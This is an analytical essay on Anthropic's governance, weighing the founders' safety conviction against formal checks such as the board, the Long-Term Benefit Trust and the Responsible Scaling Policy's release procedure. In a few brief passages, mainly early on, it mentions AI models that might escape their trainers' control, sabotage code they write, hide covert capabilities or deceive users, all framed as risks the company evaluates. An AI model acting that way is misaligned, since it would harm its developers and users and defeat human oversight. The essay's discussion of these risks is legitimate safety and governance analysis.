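# Founders' conviction and formal checks as safeguards at Anthropic

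## Who makes safety decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic is an American company that builds large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' profit with a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before its first public sale of shares, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company's leaders also believe this technology could go catastrophically wrong. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or might escape the control of the people who trained it. So Anthropic regularly has to decide whether a finished product is too dangerous to sell, which most companies never have to do.

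Anthropic's founders sincerely believe that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that the company must act on that risk. Some people argue that Anthropic can be trusted with safety decisions because this conviction does more to keep it careful than any safety team or board could. Critics answer that conviction is fragile without a formal check, meaning a rule or body that can stop or reverse the founders' decisions without their consent. Others think Anthropic already has such a check in its board and in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and elect most of its directors. Judging between these views requires knowing who makes which decisions.

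### The founders

Anthropic's prospectus lists seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. The company often refers to an eighth, Ben Mann, who has been there since the founding in January 2021 and now co-leads Anthropic Labs, its experimental arm. But a footnote in the filing shows that Mann has no part in the founders' joint vote, as Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

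All of them worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left in 2020, according to Stephanie Palazzolo's organisation chart of Anthropic for The Information. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research and Daniela Amodei its vice-president of safety and policy. The usual explanation, also given in *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile by the investment site InterCapital, is that the group disagreed with OpenAI's direction on AI safety. Dario Amodei has emphasised a different reason, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and carry out your own.

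Some of Anthropic's founders were working on AI risk before the company existed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his own work on the subject to 2016 and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Olah co-wrote. He thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Someone who believes this has a reason to help build AI. The belief also implies that the builders' judgement matters a great deal, which is where the argument from conviction starts.

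All seven founders are still among the company's leaders nearly six years after its founding, according to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026). Dario Amodei is chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Kaplan is chief science officer. McCandlish was chief technology officer until October 2025, when he became chief architect. Clark, a former journalist who ran the policy team for years, became head of public benefit in March 2026. Olah has led interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings, and Brown has managed the computing power for training.

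The founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single Class F share owned by their joint company, the Founder LLC. The trust elects four of the seven directors.

### How a new model gets released

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the rules for safety decisions. It is a voluntary document that the company first issued in September 2023 and has revised eight times. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Suppose that, under this version, Anthropic has trained a model clearly more capable than any it has sold.

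Anthropic's own staff test the model. They include the Frontier Red Team, which, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page, stress-tests models to find the full extent of their capabilities, with a focus on cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems. Other tests concern the model's propensities, such as whether it deceives users. Outside parties run some of the evaluations. Anthropic may also use the model internally before releasing it to customers, which carries its own risks because a model that writes Anthropic's code could sabotage it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section on the review that precedes such internal use.

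Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering the catastrophic risk from all its released models and from the more worrying ones it uses only internally. The company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and write the draft. For each threat, they must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. In the August report, the part on misalignment, which means models pursuing aims that their makers did not intend, takes up about sixty pages before the appendices. Its argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Claude also reviewed the assessment.

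Anthropic circulates the draft among staff for criticism, and usually sends it to trusted outsiders too. It also commits to sharing the unredacted final report with at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted version with everyone who has ordinary clearance.

Under Anthropic's policy, no committee formally recommends for or against a release. The experts send their report, with the comments attached, to the two people who decide. At OpenAI, by contrast, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards before the chief executive or a designated alternative decides, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

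The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the safety policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it. The policy contains no rule for what happens if they disagree.

The two people who approve a risk report must promptly send it to the board and the trust afterwards, along with their decisions and the staff's comments. In one potentially important exception, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report themselves if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to proceed. The policy uses that term for the argument that Anthropic can go ahead even if it thinks AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, because rivals would impose most of that risk anyway. But the policy does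 not assign anyone outside management to determine whether the argument played a major role, so the people who want to proceed may also be the ones who make that judgment.

Outside reviewers also receive the report only after the chief executive and the officer have signed. When the policy calls for a full external review, the reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The company writes that it will try to work toward having the external review finished before the board and the trust complete theirs, but the review would still come after the signatures.

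These steps govern risk reports, which Anthropic does not publish with every new model. If it releases a model between two reports, and the model is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. The policy sets out no steps for approving this shorter document, only the officer's general duty to approve relevant decisions on developing or deploying models, based on the company's risk assessments. A new frontier model could therefore reach the public on the officer's approval, together with whatever say the chief executive has as head of the company, with the full procedure following some months later.

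### The Responsible Scaling Officer and the safety teams

Much therefore depends on one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic committed to appointing one in its first safety policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. McCandlish held the post until October 2024, when Kaplan took over. The current policy lists the officer's duties but does not name the officer, so the text would not show a later change. If Kaplan still holds the post, both people who approve a risk report are founders who have a voice in the Founder LLC.

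The policy has no rule on who appoints the officer, for how long, or who can dismiss him. An ordinary employee in the job who refused to approve a release would be defying the chief executive with little to support the refusal. A founder could refuse more easily, having a senior post and a share in the founders' vote, but is likely to see things as the chief executive does and so has less reason to refuse. Neither kind of officer is a formal check, because the officer would either be one of the founders or have no protection from them.

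Staff who suspect a breach of the policy can report it, anonymously if they like, to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one of the people who can receive it must be a director. This is the only part of the policy that gives employees a direct route past management to the board, and it covers only breaches of the rules. A researcher who thinks a release is within the rules but still a mistake has to use the ordinary channels.

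It is harder to establish where those channels lead, because the policy doesn't specify whom the safety teams report to. Public information suggests that they report to founders. TechCrunch reported in May 2024 that Jan Leike, who had just left OpenAI to lead a safety team at Anthropic, would report directly to Kaplan. Olah has run the interpretability work himself. In March 2026 Anthropic put the Frontier Red Team into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute, under Clark. None of these reporting lines goes to the board or the trust. Some of them may have changed, though, since the evidence for them dates from different times and the company grew from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to around 3,000 by May 2026, according to The Information.

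### Formal and real authority

The safety policy is a set of promises that the company can amend. The prospectus is a legal document, but it is vaguer than the policy about who makes safety decisions. Stokel-Walker wrote in Tech Policy Press in November 2026 that it "isn't immediately clear" from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. He quoted Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, making the narrower point that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for deferring to the board.

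Under Delaware law, a company's board by default manages its business or directs the people who do, so Anthropic's directors could order the chief executive to hold a model back whether or not the prospectus mentions releases. It is less certain that they would know enough, soon enough, to give that order. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions, which tends to go to whoever has the information.

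In their model, a principal, such as a board, has the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as a manager, can propose one. Both put effort into finding out which projects are good. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*. If the principal succeeds, she picks her favourite. If only the agent succeeds, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, she accepts his proposal, since a blind choice could be disastrous and his aims overlap with hers. If both fail, no project goes ahead. For example, if *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9, the principal effectively decides 20% of the time and the agent 72%, although she always has the formal right to decide.

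How hard will she look? Call her gain from her own favourite project *B*, and her average gain from the agent's favourite α*B*, where α lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the overlap in their aims. Before the cost of effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*,

so a small increase in *E* is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* per unit. With *e* at 0.9, that comes to 0.73*B* if α is 0.3, and only 0.19*B* if α is 0.9. A principal who thinks that her agent wants what she wants has little reason to investigate for herself. Investigating has a hidden cost besides. The agent's return on his own effort is proportional to 1 − *E*, so the more often she makes the choice herself, the less trouble he takes to find anything out.

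Anthropic fits this model fairly well, with the directors and trustees as principal and the founders as agent. *E* is low because the directors and trustees normally learn of a decision on a risk report after the chief executive and the officer have made it, and from a document that the company's own experts wrote. If they also believe that the founders share their aims, they have little reason to raise *E*. This may be sensible, because if the belief is right, light supervision has almost no downside and leaves the people with the knowledge free to use it. But light supervision is unlikely to reveal whether the belief is wrong.

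Dario Amodei, in turn, depends on the people who chose the tests and wrote up the results, because he cannot rerun hundreds of evaluations before he approves a report. Those people therefore have some authority over a release, even though they do not sign the approval. Outsiders see little of this. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Amodei wrote in an essay in late November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The chief executive's announcement fits equally well with his having made the decision and with his having accepted someone else's.

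### Power, cause and adequacy

Arguments about the founders often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that the founders hold authority over safety, that their conviction is what makes the company careful, and that the result is good enough.

The claim about authority is the easiest to test because much of the evidence is in written rules. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share. The safety policy supports this view for releases, since the normal procedure includes the chief executive's approval but not the board's. The trust's hold on a majority of board seats is evidence against founder control, as is the fact that any executive depends on the experts below them.

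Reading Anthropic's rules is not enough to tell whether its founders' conviction makes the company careful. That depends on how the company would behave under leaders who did not believe AI was dangerous. It might still be careful, because business customers dislike unpredictable products, regulators can impose fines, and employees who joined for the safety mission can leave. The most informative cases are those where caution hurt the business and none of these pressures required it. A good safety culture is weaker evidence than it looks, because either the founders or the people they hired might have produced it.

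People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether Anthropic's safety culture is adequate, because adequacy depends on the standard used. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls that culture relatively strong but inadequate, because of how hard the technical problem is. If the world mainly needs AI companies that care about safety and run their operations well, he thinks Anthropic can meet that standard. If the problems are much harder than that, he expects things to go badly for everyone, however sincere the founders are.

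Anthropic does not treat its leaders' good intentions as a sufficient standard for the industry. Its safety policy makes recommendations for all developers of frontier AI, and says the best way to implement them is probably to have third parties judge whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. For AI that can automate research, the policy recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing the rules on how staff may use the models. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

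## The case for relying on founders who take the risk seriously

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it asked buyers to accept its founders' control largely because of who the founders are. The company wrote in its prospectus that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt the share price, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters story about an early copy of the filing. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, objected that public shareholders must take the founders' fitness on faith because their votes cannot change the arrangement.

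The founders explain why they deserve this trust mostly by pointing to their shared beliefs and sincerity. Dario Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the people who left OpenAI with him believed models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, but that this alone would not give the models good values, so somebody had to work on safety as well. He said they also trusted each other and wanted to keep working together. In a later interview with the entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei spoke of "my conviction and the conviction of my co-founders" at the founding.

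An insincere founder could say all this too, so the interviews alone are weak evidence of conviction. The prospectus isn't much better. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used it to play down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. The more interesting part of the case is what sincere founders can achieve with their authority that a rule or an independent body could not.

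### Judgement where the rules run out

Safety rules have to be written before the situations they are meant for, and in AI the hazards tend to arrive with the capabilities. A rule about which questions a chatbot may answer on viruses does not help with a model that writes much of its developer's code and could hide a flaw in it. Anthropic's frequent revisions of its own safety policy suggest that even people who think about these risks full-time cannot foresee very much. How careful the company is in practice therefore depends on who makes the decisions that the current policy does not cover. Supporters of the founders want that person to be someone who already worries about catastrophe.

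Political scientists call this intuition the *ally principle*. It is part of the theory of delegation, which they use to explain why legislatures leave decisions to agencies. Under it, a principal should delegate to the agent whose aims are closest to her own, and allow more freedom the closer those aims are.

A simple model shows why. Let the outcome be *p* + ω, where *p* is the chosen policy and ω is a circumstance that nobody can predict, with mean zero and variance σ². The principal, who stands for the public, wants the outcome to be zero, and her loss is the outcome squared. If she has to fix the policy in advance, her best choice is *p* = 0. She then loses ω² each time, or σ² on average, because a fixed policy can't adjust to circumstances she didn't foresee.

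Now suppose she delegates to an agent who sees ω before acting. The agent can cancel out the surprise completely, but wants the outcome to be *b* rather than zero. So the agent chooses *p* = *b* − ω, the outcome is *b*, and the principal loses *b*². She should delegate whenever

*b*² < σ².

If σ² = 4, her loss is 1 when she delegates to an agent with a bias of 1 and 4 when she uses the crude rule, so delegating is better for her. With an agent whose bias is 3, her loss from delegating rises to 9, and she would do better with the rule. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured either quantity at Anthropic. In Anthropic's case, the bias *b* might be how much more risk the founders would accept than the public would, perhaps because they expect to gain from a successful company or think a rival would take the same risk anyway.

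The public does not know *b* either. Suppose she thinks it is 3 with probability *q* and otherwise 1. Her expected loss from delegation is then 1 + 8*q*, which is below 4 as long as *q* is less than three-eighths. When rules are bad enough, it can therefore make sense to rely on the founders' judgement despite a substantial chance that their aims are far from the public's.

But the model leaves out several relevant risks. In the model, the agent sees ω perfectly, but real founders can misjudge a hazard, and founders who think alike may all misjudge it in the same way. The agent's bias is also fixed, whereas money and competition may increase founders' bias after the principal has given up control. Finally, the model averages losses across many decisions, which is a poor fit for founders whose main worry is a disaster that nobody could recover from.

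The biggest problem may be that the principal has only two options. In reality she could let the founders decide and give someone else the power to stop them. This would keep most of the benefit of their knowledge while limiting the harm if *b* turned out to be large. The ally principle is therefore a good argument against running an AI company by a fixed rulebook, but a much weaker one against a formal check.

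The people who fill the gaps in Anthropic's rules also have a large say in rewriting them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed such revisions in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, about his move from the grant-maker to help design Claude's character. He argued that companies' freedom to revise these policies, even by the proper procedure, shows the limits of relying on voluntary rules. He did not conclude that founders should be in control. A supporter of the founders could reply that if written promises are this easy to change, it matters more who is in charge of them. A critic would want some rules that the founders cannot amend.

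### Safety teams under unsympathetic leaders

Amodei's experience at OpenAI made him doubt how much people below the top leadership, including a strong, separate safety team, can do to make an AI company safer. He had led the work on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Yet he found that the people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety research and releases, as The Decoder reported from a July 2025 interview. He said he left because he had lost trust in their sincerity, not because of technical disagreements. He gave Bloomberg's Emily Chang much the same explanation in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), citing distrust and dishonesty.

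A safety team depends on the company's leaders for almost everything, including computing power for its experiments and access to new models early enough for the results to matter. Leaders who think the danger is exaggerated can withhold both without announcing a change of policy. Jan Leike complained of a shortage of computing power when he left OpenAI's safety team in 2024. Leaders can also let the team do excellent work, read its report and release the model anyway. The team may then do some harm by making the company look more careful than it is.

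Leaders who share the safety team's worries have no motive for doing either. They want to know what the team finds because they would be afraid of unknowingly releasing a dangerous model. On this view, the team is still useful, but mainly as a source of information for leaders who already intend to act on it.

But Amodei's reasoning also applies to his own company. An Anthropic researcher who came to doubt his sincerity would be in roughly the position he was in at OpenAI, since the safety teams appear to report to founders. Amodei responded by leaving and starting a competitor. Very few employees could do that, and each one who did would add another company to the race.

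The argument also applies only to teams that leaders can underfund or overrule. A team with a guaranteed budget and a veto that the chief executive could not lift would no longer need sympathetic leaders to be effective. Defenders of the founders can answer that someone would still have to choose the head of that team, and the public would have to trust whoever made the choice. Even so, two separate groups would have to fail before a dangerous model was released.

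### Refusing investors

Sincere founders are not much use if shareholders can remove them. In an ordinary listed company, investors who object to an expensive delay can vote out the directors, and new directors can dismiss the chief executive.

With one vote per share, Anthropic's founders would be exposed to this. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and that 846.8 million shares make up about 5% of the company, which implies that the seven together own only around a tenth of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* also said that without special voting rights, the founders' combined stake would give them a limited voice once public shareholders arrived.

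The Class F share removes that danger because it decides any general shareholder vote, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Amazon and Google, two of the biggest investors, have even less say than the public. They own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, before a slight dilution from extra shares in the offering, but Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that both hold a class with no vote on general matters. If the founders want to hold back a profitable model, unhappy investors can complain or sell their shares but cannot outvote them.

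The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so keeping a fifth would leave each with about $4 billion. Supporters can argue that someone with that much has little personal reason to take risks for more money. Giving away shares also doesn't remove the founders' power, because, as Lichtenberg explains, a founder can give away 98% of the shares and keep a say over the controlling vote.

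I would be easy to make too much of the pledge, though.

Giving money away does not remove the founders' interest in the share price, since someone who plans to spend $16 billion on good causes has an altruistic reason to want it to be $20 billion. Also, the fewer shares the founders keep, the less money they lose from a bad decision.

Votes also do not protect Anthropic from its bills, so the founders can refuse their shareholders far more easily than they can refuse the suppliers they have promised to pay. According to Zinner, the company had contracts worth roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, which comfortably covers that first year. After that, it needs a great deal of revenue, which a long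 pause would put at risk.

Shareholders also sometimes want more caution than founders do. The Reuters story that Ya Libnan reposted cites Meta, whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has special voting shares. Meta spent years resisting shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject. Voting control lets founders ignore investors who want more caution as well as those who want less. It therefore helps safety only if the founders are more careful than their shareholders, which is plausible at Anthropic, but the argument assumes it.

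### Seven people instead of one

Founder control usually means control by one person, and people who worry about it often think of Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk. But at Anthropic, a majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so Dario Amodei needs at least three of the others to agree with him.

He chose from the start to split the company about equally among its seven co-founders. Almost everyone told him that having so many was a disaster and that they would soon be fighting, he recalled on Cheeky Pint, a podcast hosted by John Collison of Stripe. With roughly equal stakes, no founder has much more to gain than the others from a commercially tempting decision, and none depends on a dominant owner for their wealth.

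Requiring a majority vote of the seven founders could make reckless decisions less likely than leaving them to one founder. Suppose each founder has a 20% chance of supporting a reckless proposal and decides independently. A single controlling founder would approve it 20% of the time, while four or more of the seven would support it only about 3% of the time. The benefit shrinks as the founders' views become more alike, and disappears if they always agree.

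These seven people were friends and colleagues before they were founders, and two of them are siblings. In a conversation Anthropic recorded with its co-founders, Kaplan, a former physics professor, joked that he went into AI because he was bored and wanted to spend more time with his friends. Long friendship may make it easier for the others to tell Amodei he is wrong, but it also means nobody picked the group for its variety of opinion.

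A more basic limitation is that the seven vote only on shareholder matters, not on releases. The other six also could not remove Amodei as chief executive through the Class F share alone, because the trust elects most of the directors. They can argue with him and, if that fails, resign. A public resignation by two or three founders would badly damage a company that presents itself as their shared mission, so he has good reason to listen to them. But this informal influence works only if the others are willing to object and are told about the decision in time.

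### Hiring and budgets

Before a company decides to release a model, its staff make many smaller decisions. Managers settle how many people work on safety and how much computing power goes to testing instead of the next product. Researchers decide whether to follow up a strange result. No board could review all these choices, and an outside inspector would never hear about most of them. If the people making them take the risk seriously, the company may be careful in thousands of decisions that no formal check covers. I find this argument harder to dismiss than the others, because a rule or a veto can stop a bad decision but can't easily make people curious enough to investigate a strange result.

 

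Founders can shape these choices through whom they hire and what they reward. Fortune reported that Amodei speaks to the whole staff every two weeks about his vision for the company. He believes Anthropic has done extraordinarily well at making employees feel that the mission is sincere and that their colleagues are there "for the right reason". Budgets can reflect the same priorities. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had chosen not to build image and video generators, although they would sell, so that it could use the computing power for research and safety.

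Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic is a small piece of evidence that the founders' attitude affects who works there, since leaders who dismissed the risk would have found it harder to recruit him. He wrote that he felt more comfortable going to Anthropic than to some of its competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety. He also expected the company to do more good than harm. He thought it was unusually likely to do useful things that developers of the most advanced models are well placed to do, such as studying alarming behaviour in those models and telling the public about it.

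Hiring people who share a worry has drawbacks. Carlsmith had heard complaints of groupthink at Anthropic, and of overconfidence about how far the company would put safety ahead of ordinary commercial incentives. Some critics partly blamed the leadership. He said he could not judge this from outside. Growth creates a different problem, because a founder who once knew every employee now has to pass on his convictions to thousands of people, many of whom may have joined for the salary or the shares.

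Carlsmith's support for the company was also much more qualified than the language of the prospectus. He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He was wary of any hope that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, and that he wished he were more confident it would do so if it had to.

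## The case that conviction without constraint is fragile

Many of Anthropic's critics see Carlsmith's doubt about whether the company would drop out of the race as nearly the whole problem. Many of them belong to the same AI safety movement as the founders and consider AI at least as dangerous as the founders do. Some accept that the founders are sincere but object that a sincere belief is most likely to give way when acting on it requires a large sacrifice, and that nobody outside the founding group could prevent this.

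Others argue that conviction never restrained the founders much. By the journalist Karen Hao's account, Dario Amodei urged OpenAI to make its language models larger as fast as possible but not to release them immediately, so that a careful group could get ahead and then take its time. He, Kaplan, Brown and McCandlish co-wrote a 2020 paper on how predictably models improve with more data and computing power. GPT-3 followed that year and drew other companies' attention to the approach. On this reading, people who feared AI did as much as anyone to speed it up, partly because they feared it. The history is well documented, but we can only guess at the harm, because it depends on how long everyone else would have taken without them.

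### How judgement bends

Sincere people can become less careful without deciding to, even when they could defend each step. Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time. Because the test also raises false alarms, the team reasonably reruns it when a model fails, and releases the model if the second result is clean. Nobody reruns a test that the model passed. If errors in the two runs are independent, the chance of catching a dangerous model drops to 64%, and allowing one more rerun would lower it to 51%.

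Financial incentives affect which results people re-examine. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, made a related point in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). She said AI companies have such strong commercial reasons to launch fast that any testing or approval required before a release could easily be rushed. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. Anthropic's risk reports follow a similar schedule, although its own staff write them.

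Anthropic's founders can argue, and may well be right, that if the company stops, less careful rivals will take the lead. But that argument would justify continuing at almost any level of danger, as long as a rival is close behind. A founder who accepts it can become steadily more frightened and still never decide to stop. Huamani, in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that one Anthropic researcher was leaving because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly.

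Carlsmith planned for these pressures. He expected Anthropic to be something of an echo chamber, and thought that people in general absorb the views around them quite easily. He also worried that owning shares could make him reluctant to push for anything that hurt the business. So he meant to keep in touch with people who saw AI differently, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or watch the shares lose their value. He had also published many of his main views before joining, so he and others can compare his later views with them. The founders could copy some of this, but they can't easily get a newcomer's distance from a company they have built their careers around.

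Some evidence suggests that money does not dull worry. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, said that more senior employees are generally more concerned about outcomes as bad as human extinction, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Senior staff usually own the most shares, so if wealth made people complacent, one would expect them to be less concerned. But someone who still sees the danger accurately may lose the ability to see any response to it other than building the next model.

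Employees with shares face the same pull as the founders, and critics have their own interest in being proved right about a company they have long distrusted. The argument supports giving some power over releases to people who would lose nothing from a delay. It is only a weak reason to prefer different executives.

### Promises that the company can rewrite

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He knows the song will change his mind, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release.

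A company's safety promise can need the same treatment. Imagine one that promises to shelve any model that fails a safety test. Making the promise is worth 3 to the company, because it attracts recruits and reassures regulators. Later it tests a model. If the model fails, shelving it would cost the company 10, while releasing it would cost 4, counting the founders' own fear of doing harm. Let *p* be the chance of failure. A promise that the company cannot escape is worth

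3 − 10*p*,

whereas making no promise and releasing regardless is worth −4*p*. The binding promise is better whenever *p* is below one-half. A company that thinks failure unlikely should therefore want to bind itself, and it can make the promise quite sincerely.

Then the model fails. The company has already gained the 3, so it compares only the loss of 10 from withholding the model with the loss of 4 from releasing it, and it prefers to release. Economists call this *time inconsistency*: the best plan at the start is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, although nobody's values have changed. Outsiders who see this coming will not believe a promise that the company can rewrite. With *p* at 0.2, a binding promise is worth 1 to the company, a rewritable promise that nobody believes is worth −0.8, and a rewritable promise that people believe is worth 2.2.

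Critics think Anthropic was in that last position for years. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to hold back models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the safety policy bound them to the mast. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes both him and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who observed that people want commitments precisely so that they can rely on them in unfavourable conditions. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalled Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing forward the frontier of AI capabilities. After Anthropic abandoned that commitment, he said, the safety policy became the reason not to worry.

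The safety policy promise is better documented than the promise about the frontier. Anthropic published the policy, and it used the word "commit". The evidence for the frontier promise is mostly people's memories of private conversations, and Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic may never strictly have made it. He still blames the company for not correcting the impression that it had while people chose careers based on it.

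Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, defended the new version on the day of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the document. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that the policy was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that. Drake Thomas, another employee, thought the new policy was better, but that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had shown poor judgement in making the old commitments sound so ironclad.

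Karnofsky's deeper objection is to binding promises as such, because nobody yet knows enough to choose them well. A company tied to a badly chosen rule may have to spend its effort on the wrong danger. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold because, as GovAI explains, that finding could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A company bound by a promise may thus be tempted to skew its measurements rather than break the promise. This is a good reason to avoid strict rules when a company interprets its own tests, but a much weaker one when somebody else interprets them.

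A promise the company can rewrite still has some force if breaking it hurts the company. In the example, the company will keep its word if the trust it would lose by breaking it is worth more than 6. Mowshowitz thinks the old policy worked through public anger, and that Anthropic was wrong to treat that anger as one more reason to have no commitments. But the penalty has to grow with the business. If the loss from shelving a model grows from 10 to 100, and the loss from releasing it stays at 4, the lost trust must be worth more than 96. A few weeks of angry posts might not deter a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts.

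Not all of the critics think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought dropping it was right, but he wanted people to hold the company to account for having made it. Mowshowitz preferred an honest announcement in advance to a quiet breach later. He concluded that Anthropic's leaders would do whatever they thought was right, and that everyone else could decide how far to trust them. He did not infer that the company had stopped caring about safety.

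### People chosen for agreement

If the leaders' judgement is the only remaining safeguard, it is weaker the more alike they think. Anthropic's seven founders chose each other largely because they agreed about how AI would develop and what to do about it. Someone who thought nobody should build such AI models would not have joined them.

Statistics offers a way to measure what this agreement costs. Let *n* people each estimate a risk, with errors of variance *s*², and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of the group's average is

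(*s*²/*n*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With *k* independent people it would be *s*²/*k*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

*k* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

If the correlation between the founders' errors, ρ, is zero, their seven opinions count as seven independent ones. If ρ is 0.6, they count as 7/4.6, or about 1.5. Adding more people whose errors are just as correlated hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would count as only 1/ρ, or about 1.7. An eighth such person would add about 0.02. But an equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add 1 if the group gave that opinion its proper weight. Even if the outsider's errors had four times the variance, the opinion would add 0.25.

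The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the correlation between the founders' errors, and it probably varies by subject. Clark, who came from journalism, and Kaplan, a physicist, may make quite different mistakes about how a government will respond to a warning. But all seven founders have bet their careers on the view that it is wise to build powerful models in order to make them safe. Their errors on that question could be almost perfectly correlated, in which case seven founders would guard against error little better than one.

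Correlated judges can still be the best ones available. Seven independent people who knew much less about AI would do worse than the founders if the variance of their errors were more than 4.6 times as large. A difference that large might well exist on a technical matter, such as whether a strange test result signals real danger. It is less plausible on a question such as how much risk the public should bear, where building models gives the founders no obvious advantage.

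The formula also describes people who form their opinions separately and then average them, whereas founders talk to each other first. The group does better than its average if they argue well, because one person with a good objection can persuade the other six, and worse if the others defer to Amodei. Carlsmith had a similar worry about the wider field. He thought so many safety researchers now work at Anthropic that it could make the whole community think alike and leave fewer people willing to criticise the company. He accepted that he would add to the problem by joining.

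### Telling conviction from talk

Critics who doubt the founders' sincerity argue instead that even if conviction were an adequate safeguard, outsiders would have no direct way to check that the founders have it.

Bayes' rule shows why a founder's public statements are weak evidence of sincerity. Suppose the odds that a founder is sincere start out even. A sincere founder would almost certainly say in public that AI could be catastrophic, perhaps with a probability of 95%. An insincere one running a company famous for safety would very likely say it too, perhaps 90% of the time, because employees and customers expect it. Hearing the statement therefore raises the chance of sincerity only from 50% to about 51%. A sacrifice is much stronger evidence. If half of sincere founders would give up a large contract over safety, but only a tenth of insincere ones would, seeing a founder do so raises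 the chance from 50% to 83%.

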